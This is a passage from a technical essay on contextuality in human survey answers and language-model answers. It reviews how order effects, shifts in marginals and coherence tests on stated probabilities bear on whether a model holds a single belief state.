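| Yes to both | 1/2 | 0 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0 | 1/2 |
| No to both | 1/2 | 0 |

Each man gets a yes half the time in both orders, so the shifts are zero and the approval ratings alone show no effect of order. But the two answers always match in one order and always differ in the other, so the probability of disagreement changes by 1, which is the maximum contextuality for a pair of questions.

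Direct influence and contextuality can also occur together. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. In the first order, half the respondents say yes to both questions and half say no to both. In the second order, one question still gets a yes half the time, but the other gets a yes three quarters of the time, so the total shift is 0.25. Given these rates, the two answers in the second order must differ at least 25% of the time. If they differ exactly that often, the shift accounts for all of the disagreement. If they differ 45% of the time, the remaining 0.20 is attributed to contextuality.

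The same allowance works for longer loops. With three questions asked in pairs, the probabilities of disagreement could sum to at most 2 when the marginals were equal. CbD raises this limit by the sum of the shifts in the three marginals. The model that always answers yes to the first question and no to the second reached a sum of 3, the largest possible. Each of its three marginals shifts by 1, so its limit is 5. The model is therefore noncontextual, and position bias alone no longer produces a false positive.

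### The QQ equality

The close match between 0.221 and 0.225 fits a rule that two psychologists, Wang and Busemeyer, had derived. Under this rule, called the QQ (quantum question) equality, two answers disagree equally often whichever question comes first. The marginals can still change, as they did for Clinton and Gore. Wang, Busemeyer and others later found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

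They derived the rule from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, without assuming that the brain is a quantum device. In the simplest version, a person's state of belief is represented by an arrow of length one. Yes and no to the Clinton question are two perpendicular directions, and yes and no to the Gore question are the same two directions rotated by an angle δ. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction, and once the person gives the answer, the arrow lies along that direction. Whatever a person has just answered about Clinton, the probability of the opposite answer about Gore is therefore sin²δ. The angle is the same when the Gore question comes first, so the probability of giving opposite answers is also the same.

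This simplest version does not fit the poll. If half the respondents say yes to Clinton first, it predicts that half will then say yes to Gore, whatever the angle, but 60% did. In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) derived further equations that the simplest models must satisfy and found that most of the existing datasets violated them. More elaborate versions, in which an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction, still imply the QQ equality but need not satisfy those further equations. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports order experiments that tested whether quantum-like models could explain why people sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A. The results conflicted with the models' predictions.

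The QQ equality does not require a quantum model at all. Kang proves that it also holds for a simple classical mechanism. With probability r, a respondent repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If c and g are the probabilities of a yes to Clinton and to Gore when each comes first, the probability of disagreement is

D = (1 − r) × [c(1 − g) + (1 − c)g]

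Swapping c and g leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly. The marginals still depend on the order, because the rating of the man asked about second moves towards the rating the other man gets when asked about first.

We can reproduce every figure in the poll this way, to within about a percentage point. Suppose that, whatever the order of the questions, 7% of people trust both men and 13% trust neither. The other 80% follow the repetition rule with r = 0.42, c = 0.54 and g = 0.76. Then about 50% of people trust Clinton when asked about him first and 58% when asked about him second. For Gore, the figures are 68% and 60%. In either order, 22% of people give different answers about the two men.

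The example shows only that we cannot tell from the equality which mechanism produced it. It does not show that people repeat themselves in this way. If they did, order effects would be largest for questions with very different ratings, but Kang notes that Wang, Busemeyer and others found almost no correlation (0.04) between the size of the order effect and the difference in ratings.

When the equality holds exactly, D₁ − D₂ is zero and the data are noncontextual, even for a quantum system. Dzhafarov notes that when physicists measure an electron's spin along two directions in sequence, the order affects the marginals but the results are always noncontextual. A finding of noncontextuality is therefore not evidence that a system is classical.

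### Experiments in which people's choices were contextual

Researchers had been looking for contextuality in human judgement since the 1990s. According to Basieva and colleagues, applying CbD to many of the earlier experiments showed that direct influence accounted for all their context-dependence. Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov then designed an experiment in which the answers within each context would depend on each other as strongly as possible.

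The experiment used Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Each participant chose one of two characters (Gerda or the Troll, or else the Snow Queen or the old Finn woman) and one of two descriptions (beautiful or unattractive, or else kind or evil). The choices had to fit the story, in which Gerda is beautiful and kind and the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil. If everyone follows the story, the four pairs of choices have the same pattern as the Popescu–Rohrlich box, an imaginary device with the maximum CHSH value of 4. About 8% of the responses did not fit the story. The marginals also shifted considerably between contexts, but not by enough to account for the pattern.

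Basieva, Cervantes, Dzhafarov and Khrennikov followed this with six experiments on 6,192 people recruited online. In one, a character called Alice orders two courses of a meal and wants exactly one of them to be high in calories. Each participant saw two of the three courses and chose for her. The table gives the percentage who chose the high-calorie option for each course:

| Course | Paired with starter | Paired with main course | Paired with dessert |
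|---|---|---|---|
| Starter (soup) | – | 34.9% | 34.7% |
| Main course (burger) | 65.1% | – | 65.8% |
| Dessert (cake) | 65.3% | 34.2% | – |

The choices of starter and main course hardly depended on which other course they were paired with, but cake was chosen almost twice as often with a starter as with a main course. These three shifts are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.311, which sum to 0.32, so the limit on the summed disagreement is 2.32. The two choices in each pair always differed, so the observed sum was 3. The experiment was contextual because this sum exceeds the limit by 0.68.

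Four of the other five experiments also gave contextual results. In the remaining one, people chose pairs of shapes with similar colours, and the marginals shifted so much that direct influence was enough to explain the data.

Each participant saw only one pair of choices in each experiment. If the same people had chosen for all three pairs of courses, their six choices would have had an observed joint distribution, but CbD assumes that answers from different contexts have no joint distribution.

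In the meal experiment, the instructions alone made the two choices differ every time, because the website did not accept two high-calorie courses or two low-calorie ones. Participants could determine only how far the marginals shifted, and the result would be contextual if those shifts totalled less than 1. Basieva and colleagues reply that the experiment with colours shows the outcome was not guaranteed.

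Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, point out that an obvious way to do the task is to choose the first course at random and then take the opposite for the second. This is the coin-tossing program from the three-question example, except that the second answer is always the opposite of the first. It produces equal marginals and the largest possible contextuality. With suitable probabilities for the first choice, it also reproduces the actual data.

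Basieva and colleagues describe a model in which each participant has settled preferences about every course, and so a definite answer to all three questions. The participant reports the two relevant answers if they satisfy Alice's request, and otherwise picks one of the permitted combinations at random. This model can fit the data from all four three-question experiments exactly. So contextual answers do not rule out a single underlying state, because the contextuality can come from the rule that turns the state into answers. A language model with fixed beliefs would behave the same way if it were instructed to give one yes and one no.

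### Deterministic answers are never contextual

Suppose a model always gives the same answers for a given question order. If the Clinton question comes first, it answers yes to both questions. If the Gore question comes first, it answers yes for Clinton and no for Gore. The model contradicts itself about Gore whenever the order changes, but its answers are noncontextual because the shift in the marginal for Gore, which is 1, fully accounts for the rise from 0 to 1 in the probability that the two answers differ.

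Dzhafarov shows that any deterministic system is noncontextual, however many questions and contexts it has. If every answer is certain, there is only one possible coupling, which lists the answers. Any two answers to the same question then differ exactly as much as they would if that pair were considered alone. A model that always answers a question about the poverty rate with yes for students and no for journalists is therefore noncontextual, whether or not it is lying.

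Answers that are nearly certain can show little contextuality. If every answer in both orders has one option with a probability of at least 0.99, the change in disagreement can exceed the summed shifts by at most 0.02. Language models often give nearly all the probability to one answer, which is called saturation and makes a noncontextual verdict almost certain. Kang found saturation in most of the question pairs in a small pilot.

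Pooling answers from noncontextual sources can produce contextual data. Suppose a second model always gives the opposite answer to the deterministic model above. Each model is noncontextual, but an equal mixture of their answers gives exactly the invented poll, which is as contextual as a poll of two questions can be. A researcher who averages over paraphrases, personas or answer labels could therefore create contextuality that no single version of the prompt shows.

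Dzhafarov obtains a similar result from uncertainty alone, using the statements "the other statement is true" and "the other statement is false". Starting from either statement, we can assume it is true or false and work out whether the other is true. Each choice of assumptions gives a deterministic system, but nothing favours one choice over another. If we give the choices equal probabilities, the resulting system is maximally contextual.

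### An ordinary program can give contextual answers

A few lines of code can produce the invented poll without any mixing of models. The program tosses a coin to answer the first question. If that question was about Clinton, it repeats the answer for Gore, and if it was about Gore, it gives the opposite answer for Clinton. The program needs only the earlier text, which a language model always has.

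Like the earlier coin-tossing program, it involves nothing quantum and nothing dishonest. It has no belief about either man to hide. A liar, however, can easily be noncontextual by telling each audience the same thing every time. Contextuality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deception, and a test for one cannot replace a test for the other.

### The dispute over the allowance for direct influence

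CbD assumes that answers to the same question differ between contexts as rarely as their marginals allow. Yearsley and Halliwell object that an influence can be much stronger than the marginals suggest. In their example, two coins each come up heads half the time, whether tossed separately or together, but always match when tossed together. One coin must be affecting the other, but neither marginal changes. They call CbD's assumption a "best case scenario", in which the influence is as easy to detect as possible, and argue that a claim of contextuality should hold even in the worst case.

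In physics, the distance between the experimenters can rule out hidden influences of this kind. Yearsley and Halliwell suspect that psychology will never have anything comparable. They think a contextual result leaves researchers to choose between a noncontextual model with unobservable influences and a contextual model that uses only observed quantities.

One argument for CbD's allowance is that small changes in the data should not cause large jumps in measured contextuality. Dzhafarov and Kujala imagine someone who counts any shift in a marginal as contextuality and looks at how the answers are correlated only when there is no shift. Suppose one marginal in the invented poll shifts by a tiny amount ε. This person would report contextuality of ε, which shrinks towards zero as ε does, then jumps to the maximum when ε reaches zero. Under CbD, the remaining contextuality is 1 − 2ε, which approaches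 the maximum smoothly. This is a good reason to correct for direct influence gradually, but it does not show that the smallest possible correction is the right one.

Tezzin, Wolfe and colleagues (2022), in *Contextuality analysis of disturbing data cannot preserve core Kochen–Specker principles*, prove that any way of extending contextuality to data with unequal marginals has a cost. They start from four principles that hold when the marginals are equal:

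- Deterministic systems are noncontextual.
- Discarding information cannot make a noncontextual system contextual.
- Neither can computing new answers from the existing ones.
- Two independent noncontextual systems are still noncontextual when we consider them together.

Their proof uses a fair coin, a biased coin that lands heads about 85% of the time, and a switch that is on in three contexts and off in the fourth. The fair coin gives the first answer. When the switch is on, the second answer copies the first if the biased coin lands heads and reverses it if it lands tails. When the switch is off, the second answer reverses the first on heads and copies it on tails. The two answers match about 85% of the time in three contexts and 15% of the time in the fourth, while every marginal stays at one half. Treating these as answers to the four CHSH questions gives an S of about 2.83, above the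 limit of 2.

The coins are independent and the switch is deterministic, so the result should be noncontextual by the four principles, but it is contextual by the standard definition. No extension can therefore keep all four principles. CbD keeps the one about deterministic systems, so it must give up at least one of the others. Tezzin and colleagues also call it "tenuous" to assume the minimum influence, because once we know an influence exists, it is hard to argue that it could not be stronger than the marginals show.

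Dzhafarov and Kujala (2023), in *Contextuality with disturbance and without*, defend extensions like CbD by showing how to rewrite any data with unequal marginals as data with equal ones. They add two contexts to the two observed ones, the closest pairing of C₁ with C₂ and the closest pairing of G₁ with G₂. Each labelled answer then appears in two contexts, with the same marginal in both, and the rewritten data are contextual in the traditional sense exactly when the original data are contextual under CbD. They conclude that any substantive requirement that holds for all data with equal marginals must also hold for all data with unequal marginals. *On Principles and Representations for Extended Contextuality* (2024) examines this argument and adds that the rewriting never turns two different systems into the same one.

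However, researchers calculate the extra contexts from the marginals rather than observing them, and the calculation uses the assumption that the critics reject. The rewriting also works with many other rules for pairing the answers, so it cannot show that the minimum is the right choice. It is a good argument that CbD is a consistent way to describe data, but it does not establish how strongly one question influenced another.

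Tezzin and colleagues suggest that a better theory would consider what causes the influence. Identifying the cause is easier for a language model than for a person. If the prompt is fixed and each token is a fresh random draw, the second answer can depend on the first only through the text of the conversation. A researcher can measure that dependence by writing the first answer into the conversation, once as a yes and once as a no, and comparing the probabilities for the second. Any contextuality that appears under these conditions comes from the model reading its own earlier answer, even if the marginal probabilities don't change.

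## Contextuality tests run on language models

Since 2024, several groups have looked for contextuality in language models. Their results range from no contextuality to CHSH values above the limit in every model. Most of the experiments asked about ambiguous words or missing pronouns rather than facts. Contextuality concerns how two answers depend on each other, and much of the disagreement comes from where each study got the second answer.

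### Filling in blanks with BERT

Lo and colleagues ran the largest test. They used BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in blanks and cannot hold a conversation, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They gave it sets of three prompts. In one set, each prompt introduces an apple and a strawberry and then continues with a sentence that has a blank for one of them:

- First prompt: "The ___ is red and the same one is round."
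- Second prompt: "The ___ is round and the same one is sweet."
- Third prompt: "The ___ is sweet and the other one is red."

The three questions are which fruit is red, which is round and which is sweet, and each prompt covers two of them. Lo and colleagues took BERT's probabilities for the two nouns and rescaled them to sum to 1. They built almost 52 million sets from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia, and 71.1% were contextual under CbD.

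However, BERT fills only one blank in each prompt, and the words "the same one" and "the other one" then determine the second answer. The three prompts also contradict each other, since a fruit that is both red and round, and therefore sweet, can't be the one that isn't red. The pattern that no joint distribution can reproduce therefore comes from the prompts rather than from BERT.

BERT's probabilities determine only how far the marginals shift. As in the experiment where people chose two courses of a meal, the set is contextual if the three shifts sum to less than 1. If BERT gives "apple" a probability of 1 in every prompt, the red fruit is the apple in the first prompt and the strawberry in the third, so the shift is 1 and the set is noncontextual. If the probability is 0.9 instead, the shift falls to 0.8 and the set becomes contextual. The 71.1% therefore mostly reflects how often BERT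 did not assign all the probability to one word.

Lo and colleagues also applied the stricter criterion that compares the contextual fraction with the signalling fraction. For these prompts, a set can pass only if the model gives both nouns a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three blanks. Only 0.148% of the sets passed, rising to 0.50% for the most similar pairs of nouns, which are presumably harder to choose between. One set that passed was about a memory and a saint, either of which could be "great", "important" or "certain". There is no fact about which of the two is great, so the test doesn't measure belief.

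### CHSH values above 2 from chatbots

Other researchers have calculated the CHSH value S, which cannot exceed 2 if a joint distribution exists. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), Diederik Aerts and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose the best example of the phrase "The Animal Acts" from combinations of two animals and two sounds, a task the group had earlier given to people. ChatGPT did the task 81 times with each of two prompts, and S was 2.25 with one and 3.09 with the other. For Gemini, the values were 2.12 and 4, the largest possible.

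The main objection is that both settings are in the same prompt. In physics, each measuring device receives only its own setting. Here, the model sees the animals and the sounds together, so the sounds on offer can change which animal it picks. A model can reach S = 4 just by knowing what noises animals make, as these illustrative choices show:

| Animals on offer | Sounds on offer | Choice | Product |
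|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear | Growls or whinnies | The horse whinnies | −1 |
| Horse or bear | Snorts or meows | The horse snorts | +1 |
| Tiger or cat | Growls or whinnies | The tiger growls | +1 |
| Tiger or cat | Snorts or meows | The cat meows | +1 |

The first option in each pair counts as +1 and the second as −1. The CHSH formula puts a minus sign in front of the first row, so S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Aerts and colleagues obtained exactly these four products from both chatbots in one version of the experiment.

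The choices in the table are deterministic, so they are noncontextual. The choice between tiger and cat depends on the sounds offered, and both choices of sound depend on the animals offered. Three marginals therefore shift by 1, which raises the limit on S from 2 to 8 under CbD. A model with one consistent set of facts about animals would produce this result. Kang says the study's interpretation is debated.

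In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) used four personas as the settings, including a surgeon and a bus driver, each with its own prompt. Under each persona, a model read a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow", and gave one meaning for each. Another model call then sorted the answers into two standard meanings per word.

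Eight runs gave values of S between 1.2 and 2.8. Both extremes came from runs of only five trials, and the longest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. Agostino and colleagues caution that CHSH assumes equal marginals and that a value above 2 could come from direct influence instead of contextuality.

The same group then ran a larger experiment, with about 32,700 trials on 32 models. In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) report 1,621 values of S, each based on ten trials with one combination of model, words and sampling settings. Of these values, 577 (35.6%) exceeded 2, including at least one for every model. They conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can account for these correlations. They report no correction for shifts in the marginals.

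The objection about putting both settings in one prompt does not apply here, because a separate instance of the model answered for each of the four personas. But the instances shared no text, so each answer depended only on its own prompt and random draws. For a given sentence and sampling settings, the four answers are independent, and multiplying their marginals gives a joint distribution, so S cannot exceed 2 in the long run, however much the personas change the meanings.

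Even in a short run, S should not exceed 2, because each trial includes an answer from all four personas and the CHSH limit holds for any average over complete sets of four answers. The higher values must come from something else in the calculation. The four correlations may have come from different sets of trials, for example because some answers were missing. Chance alone could then produce many high values. If the true value of S were exactly 2, with correlations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, estimating each correlation from ten separate trials would give a value above 2 more than 40% of the time.

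Agostino and colleagues also found that the spread of S was almost unrelated to a model's scores on standard benchmarks. They take this as evidence that S measures something the benchmarks miss, but random noise would also be unrelated to benchmark scores. The experiment tests how models interpret words rather than what they believe. A surgeon and a bus driver may well take "trunk" to mean different things, and a persona prompt is supposed to bring out such differences.

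### Pronouns chosen after another pronoun

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied whether an irrelevant sentence changes a model's choice of pronoun. One prompt asked the model to complete "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair" with "he" or "she". The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. Other versions began with a sentence about "her car" or "his car", in which the pronoun referred to the customer.

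The tests covered five open-weight models with between 7.6 and 22 billion parameters. The earlier pronoun had a large effect on the answer, and in most models it became the best predictor. The choices of four models were correlated with human stereotypes about the roles, but most of these correlations disappeared when the extra sentence was added.

Kumar and colleagues then applied CbD to 180 pairs of sentences. They used each sentence once as the introduction and once as the one to complete, which matches the two question orders in the Clinton–Gore poll. They report contextuality in 19% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for gpt-oss-20b, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4. They call this dependence on context "irreducible" because it remains after they allow for shifts in the marginal probabilities.

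In each conversation, though, the experimenters wrote the earlier pronoun and the model chose only the later one. A table for the pair needs a probability for the earlier pronoun, and that probability was not measured from the model.

The formula they print for the correlation between the two pronouns does not solve this. It multiplies the average of one pronoun by the average of the other, which treats them as independent. Let a₁ and b₁ be the averages in one order, and a₂ and b₂ the averages in the other, all between −1 and 1. Then

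|a₁b₁ − a₂b₂| = |a₁(b₁ − b₂) + b₂(a₁ − a₂)| ≤ |b₁ − b₂| + |a₁ − a₂|

The left side is the change in the correlation, and the right side is CbD's allowance for shifts in the marginals. If both sides are computed from the same averages, the result can never be contextual, so the reported percentages must come from some other calculation.

One could build a proper table by deciding how often the earlier pronoun is feminine, but the result would depend on that decision. Suppose a model always copies the earlier pronoun when it completes the mechanic's sentence, and picks at random when it completes the customer's. The two pronouns then differ 0% of the time in one order and 50% in the other. This is how the contextuality depends on the experimenter's choice:

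| Share of earlier pronouns that are feminine | Change in disagreement | Summed shift in marginals | Contextuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. It would be better to use the model's own probabilities for the first sentence alone, which Kumar and colleagues measured as their baseline.

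The comprehension checks suggest another reason for caution. When asked which of the two people the blank referred to, the models had accuracies between 45% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. If a model wrongly takes the blank to refer to the customer, repeating the customer's pronoun makes sense. The results also depended on the order of the options. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine pronoun came first in the list, but only 3% were when the feminine pronoun came first.

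The experiment is good evidence that an irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer, which matters for anyone who measures bias with isolated prompts. It is weaker evidence that the sentence changes the model's beliefs. A model could consistently give a 50% credence to the mechanic being a woman and still have to write "he" or "she". A nearby pronoun could break the tie without changing that credence.

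### Measuring the second answer after both first answers

Kang measured both answers for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, including the Clinton–Gore pair. Three were survey pairs with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. The other five were new, such as whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

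For a pair of questions P and Q, the procedure is:

1. Ask P, and record the next-token probabilities of the two permitted answers, rescaled to sum to 1.
2. Write one of the answers into the conversation as the model's own reply, ask Q, and record the probabilities again.
3. Go back, write in the other answer to P, and ask Q again.
4. Multiply the probability of each answer to P by the probability of each answer to Q that follows it. This gives the joint table for the order P, Q.
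5. Do the same with Q first.

Steps 2 and 3 are called forced branching. If a model answers yes to P 99.99% of the time, ordinary sampling would almost never show how it answers Q after answering no to P. Forced branching measures this case, and step 4 gives it a correspondingly small weight. The weights come from the model, unlike the share of feminine pronouns in the example above.

For the 13 survey-based pairs, the model answered A or B, and each prompt explained what the letters meant. Kang ran the procedure twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the results. The model assigned almost no probability to tokens other than the permitted answers. As a check, Kang sampled 200 conversations for each of six combinations of question pair, order and prompt style, and the results agreed with the calculated tables.

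One yes-or-no pair from a Cold War survey shows how the test works:

| | Change between the two orders |
|---|---|
| Probability of a yes to P | 0.001 |
| Probability of a yes to Q | 0.731 |
| Probability that the answers differ | 0.730 |

The two marginal shifts sum to 0.733 (before rounding). Since 0.730 is smaller than 0.733, the pair is noncontextual.

The figures fit a model that answers no to P in both orders and changes only its answer to Q. The shift in one marginal then accounts for the whole change in disagreement, as it did for the model that changed only its answer about Gore, and this puts the pair at the boundary. The margin of only 0.003 therefore doesn't mean the pair was close to showing an interesting form of contextuality.

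None of the 18 pairs was certified as contextual. Two were too close to the boundary to classify, so the result does not rule contextuality out. The pilot also had little chance of finding it, because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang counts a pair as saturated if, in more than half of the measurements, one answer has a probability above 0.99.

Kang tried to get more varied answers by telling the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey. With this instruction, seven of eight pairs were saturated. The instruction did change some answers. For one pair, the change in disagreement between the two orders went from 0.01 to 1.00, so the model moved from one set of near-certain answers to another.

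### What changed when A and B swapped places

Swapping the letters often had a large effect. For Qwen3-4B, the rate of disagreement was 0.560 lower in one order than in the other with one assignment of letters, and 0.924 higher in that same order after the swap. Averaging these differences gives 0.182, which obscures their size and opposite signs. In the human Clinton–Gore poll, the rate differed by only 0.004 between the two orders.

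The pair was noncontextual both times because the marginals shifted by as much as the disagreement did. But the choice of letter matters so much that neither result convincingly shows what the model believes about Clinton and Gore.

The QQ equality requires the answers to two questions to differ equally often whichever question is asked first. It held to within 0.02 for five of the 18 question pairs. For four of the 13 pairs with lettered answers, whether it held depended on which letter stood for which answer.

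The equality also doesn't show that answers are stable. For one pair, the model always answered no to both questions in one order. In the other order, it answered yes to both with probability 0.387 and no to both otherwise. The two answers matched every time in both orders, so the equality held exactly, even though the probability of a yes to each question changed by 39 percentage points.

Kang asks the model for judgements, which are closer to beliefs than an answer about the meaning of "trunk" is. But whether a politician is trustworthy has no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell whether the model's belief changed or the standard it applies did. The results also come from one small model, and larger models may be less sensitive to letters.

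### A false positive from mismatched scales

Kang cites another study that found no contextuality, *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models* (Luong Tuan, 2026). It tested whether a company's AI agents gave conflicting answers about the same task when they played different roles, such as business owner and risk reviewer. After early rounds to develop the questions, the final round had 384 calls to the model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Luong Tuan co-founded the company that sells the agent platform.

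The first analysis seemed to show contextuality, but it normalized the shifts in the marginals incorrectly. After the correction, the degree of contextuality was zero in every group. A second run with a Gemma model also gave zero.

The description fits a mismatch of scales, which is an easy mistake to make. CbD formulas often use averages in which yes counts as +1 and no as −1, which makes every change twice as large as the change in probability. For Kang's Cold War pair, the correlation changes by 2 × 0.730 = 1.460 and the marginals by 2 × 0.733 = 1.466, so no contextuality remains after subtracting the marginal shifts. Without doubling those shifts, we get 1.460 − 0.733 = 0.727, and a model that only changed its answer to one question looks strongly contextual.

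Luong Tuan also found that some apparent conflicts came from the wording. A single yes-or-no question had combined whether an operation was permitted with whether the evidence for it was ready, so two roles could answer differently without disagreeing about either. A researcher who sees a model contradict itself should check the wording of the question before drawing conclusions about the model's beliefs.

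### Why the studies disagree

The table compares how each study obtained the link between paired answers:

| Study | Reported result | What links the two answers | Allows for marginal shifts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | 71.1% of sets contextual | The wording of the prompt | Yes |
| Aerts and colleagues | S from 2.12 to 4 | The model picks both together | No |
| Agostino and colleagues (2026) | S above 2 in 35.6% of cases | Only the shared sentence and sampling settings | No |
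| Kumar and colleagues | 19–52% of pairs contextual | The model reads a pronoun the experimenters wrote | Yes |
| Kang | No pair certified as contextual | The model reads its own first answer | Yes |

No study with a positive result both measured the two answers and allowed for shifts in the marginals. Kang's study did both, but saturation made a positive result unlikely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about methods, and these studies leave open whether language models give contextual answers when they are unsure.

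None of the tests used factual questions on which the model was uncertain, either. Temperature and personas are poor substitutes for uncertainty. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a probability of 0.999 into about 0.97 without changing what the model has learned. Mixing personas adds variety, but pooling their answers can itself create contextuality.

### A test on factual questions

A test that bears on belief could use two related facts that a model is probably unsure of. For example, P could be whether the poverty rate in a particular US county was above 11% in 2020, and Q whether it was higher there than in 2019. Official statistics give the answers, and there are thousands of counties to choose from. The researcher would keep the counties for which the model's first answer has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, whichever way the letters are assigned to the answer options, and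 across several paraphrases of the question.

Kang's procedure then gives a joint table for each order. The researcher should analyse each wording and letter assignment separately before averaging anything. These invented figures show what a contextual result would look like:

| | P first | Q first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to P | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Yes to Q | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The two answers differ | 0.30 | 0.67 |

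In the first column, the model says yes to Q five times out of six after saying yes to P, and half the time after saying no. In the second, its two answers tend to differ. It says yes to P 45% of the time after saying yes to Q, and 95% of the time after saying no. The marginals are 0.6 for P and 0.7 for Q in both columns, so on their own they would look like steady credences. But the rate of disagreement between the two answers is 0.37 higher in the second column, so no single joint distribution fits both.

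Three further conditions would help explain such a result. One replaces the first question with an unrelated one, such as whether a certain river is longer than 500 kilometres. If answering yes about the river affects the later answer about poverty as much as answering yes about poverty does, the model is probably just repeating or alternating its answers.

In another, the first answer is hidden and the conversation includes only a note that it was recorded. The second answer then cannot depend on the first, so their correlation is the product of their averages, and by the inequality above the result must be noncontextual. If the analysis still finds contextuality, it contains a mistake. This check would have caught the mismatch of scales.

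The last condition presents the first answer as the result of a coin toss by someone else. A coin toss is not evidence about poverty, so it should not change the model's credence. If the model responds to its own earlier answer but not to the coin toss, it may be keeping its answers consistent. This would reflect how it conducts a conversation, and it could still have a settled credence.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and by then the answer is often nearly certain, so the researcher would have to run whole conversations many times and count the answers. With 200 conversations in each order, the difference between the two rates of disagreement has a standard error of up to 0.05. Reducing this maximum to 0.01 takes about 5,000 conversations in each order.

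If contextuality remained after all of these checks, it would be evidence against the simplest version of the single-belief assumption, in which every answer is drawn from one table of credences. The model might still have such a table but turn credences into answers using a rule that depends on the order, as people may have done when they chose meals for Alice.

The studies so far suggest that large shifts in the marginals are more likely. If a model answered yes to P with probability 0.6 when P came first and 0.2 when it came second, the test could well find no contextuality. But two researchers who asked the same questions in different orders would get very different estimates of what the model believes.

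## Whether stated probabilities obey the probability axioms

Another way to look for a single belief state is to ask a model for probabilities and check whether they obey the probability axioms. Probabilities can be incoherent even when a joint distribution over the answers exists, so this check does not test for contextuality. The check works when each conversation contains only one question, and it does not require knowing the right answers.

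### Bets that lose whatever happens

In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election, and in another it gave a 55% probability that a non-Democrat would win. Suppose the model would buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, at prices of 50 and 55 cents. If we sell it both tickets, it pays $1.05 and gets back $1, so it loses 5 cents whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities summed to less than 100%, we could make a Dutch book by buying both tickets from the model instead. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it.

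The election example comes from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, who tested three rules. These are some of Gemini's other answers from separate conversations:

| Rule | First question | Second question | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization: an event and its opposite sum to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% | 23 cents |
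| Monotonicity: an event is at least as likely as anything that implies it | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% | At least 20 cents |
| Extensionality: equivalent descriptions get equal credence | At least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 7 cents |

We can exploit the Donbass answers by selling the model the "at least 75%" ticket for 80 cents and buying the "at least 70%" ticket from it for 60 cents. This leaves the model 20 cents down, and it can't win the money back because our ticket pays out whenever its ticket does.

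Zhu and Griffiths had already found incoherent probability judgments in 2024 models, but Filbry and colleagues note that the earlier study used only simple problems about two events. Incoherence does not make stated probabilities meaningless. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that they could still be the beliefs that guide a model's decisions.

### Separate and shared conversations

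Filbry and colleagues took forecasting questions from ForecastBench, a public collection, and added negations, rewordings and versions with different thresholds. They wrote ten scenarios for each rule, with six thresholds in each monotonicity scenario and two questions in each of the others. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, the only one of the three that does not reason before answering. Each model had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1.

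When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. They then asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, so that the earlier answers were in the model's context. Violations fell for all three models and all three rules. Gemini's overall violation rate was 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one scenario out of 30.

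They conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack "a persistent common representation" between conversations. That lack would be direct evidence against a single belief state.

With only 30 scenarios, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%, but the drop is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the descriptions treated as equivalent also differ slightly in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% may be sensible.

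Noise is a bigger concern, because Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any deviation, however small, as a violation. Suppose a model has a fixed credence of 0.5 in an event, but reports 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55 with equal probability. Two reports about the same event will differ two thirds of the time, and reports about the event and its opposite will fail to sum to 1 just as often. A model with a single belief and a little noise could therefore break the rules in more than half the scenarios. This noise is too small to explain the 23-point error about Taiwan, but the published examples may not be typical.

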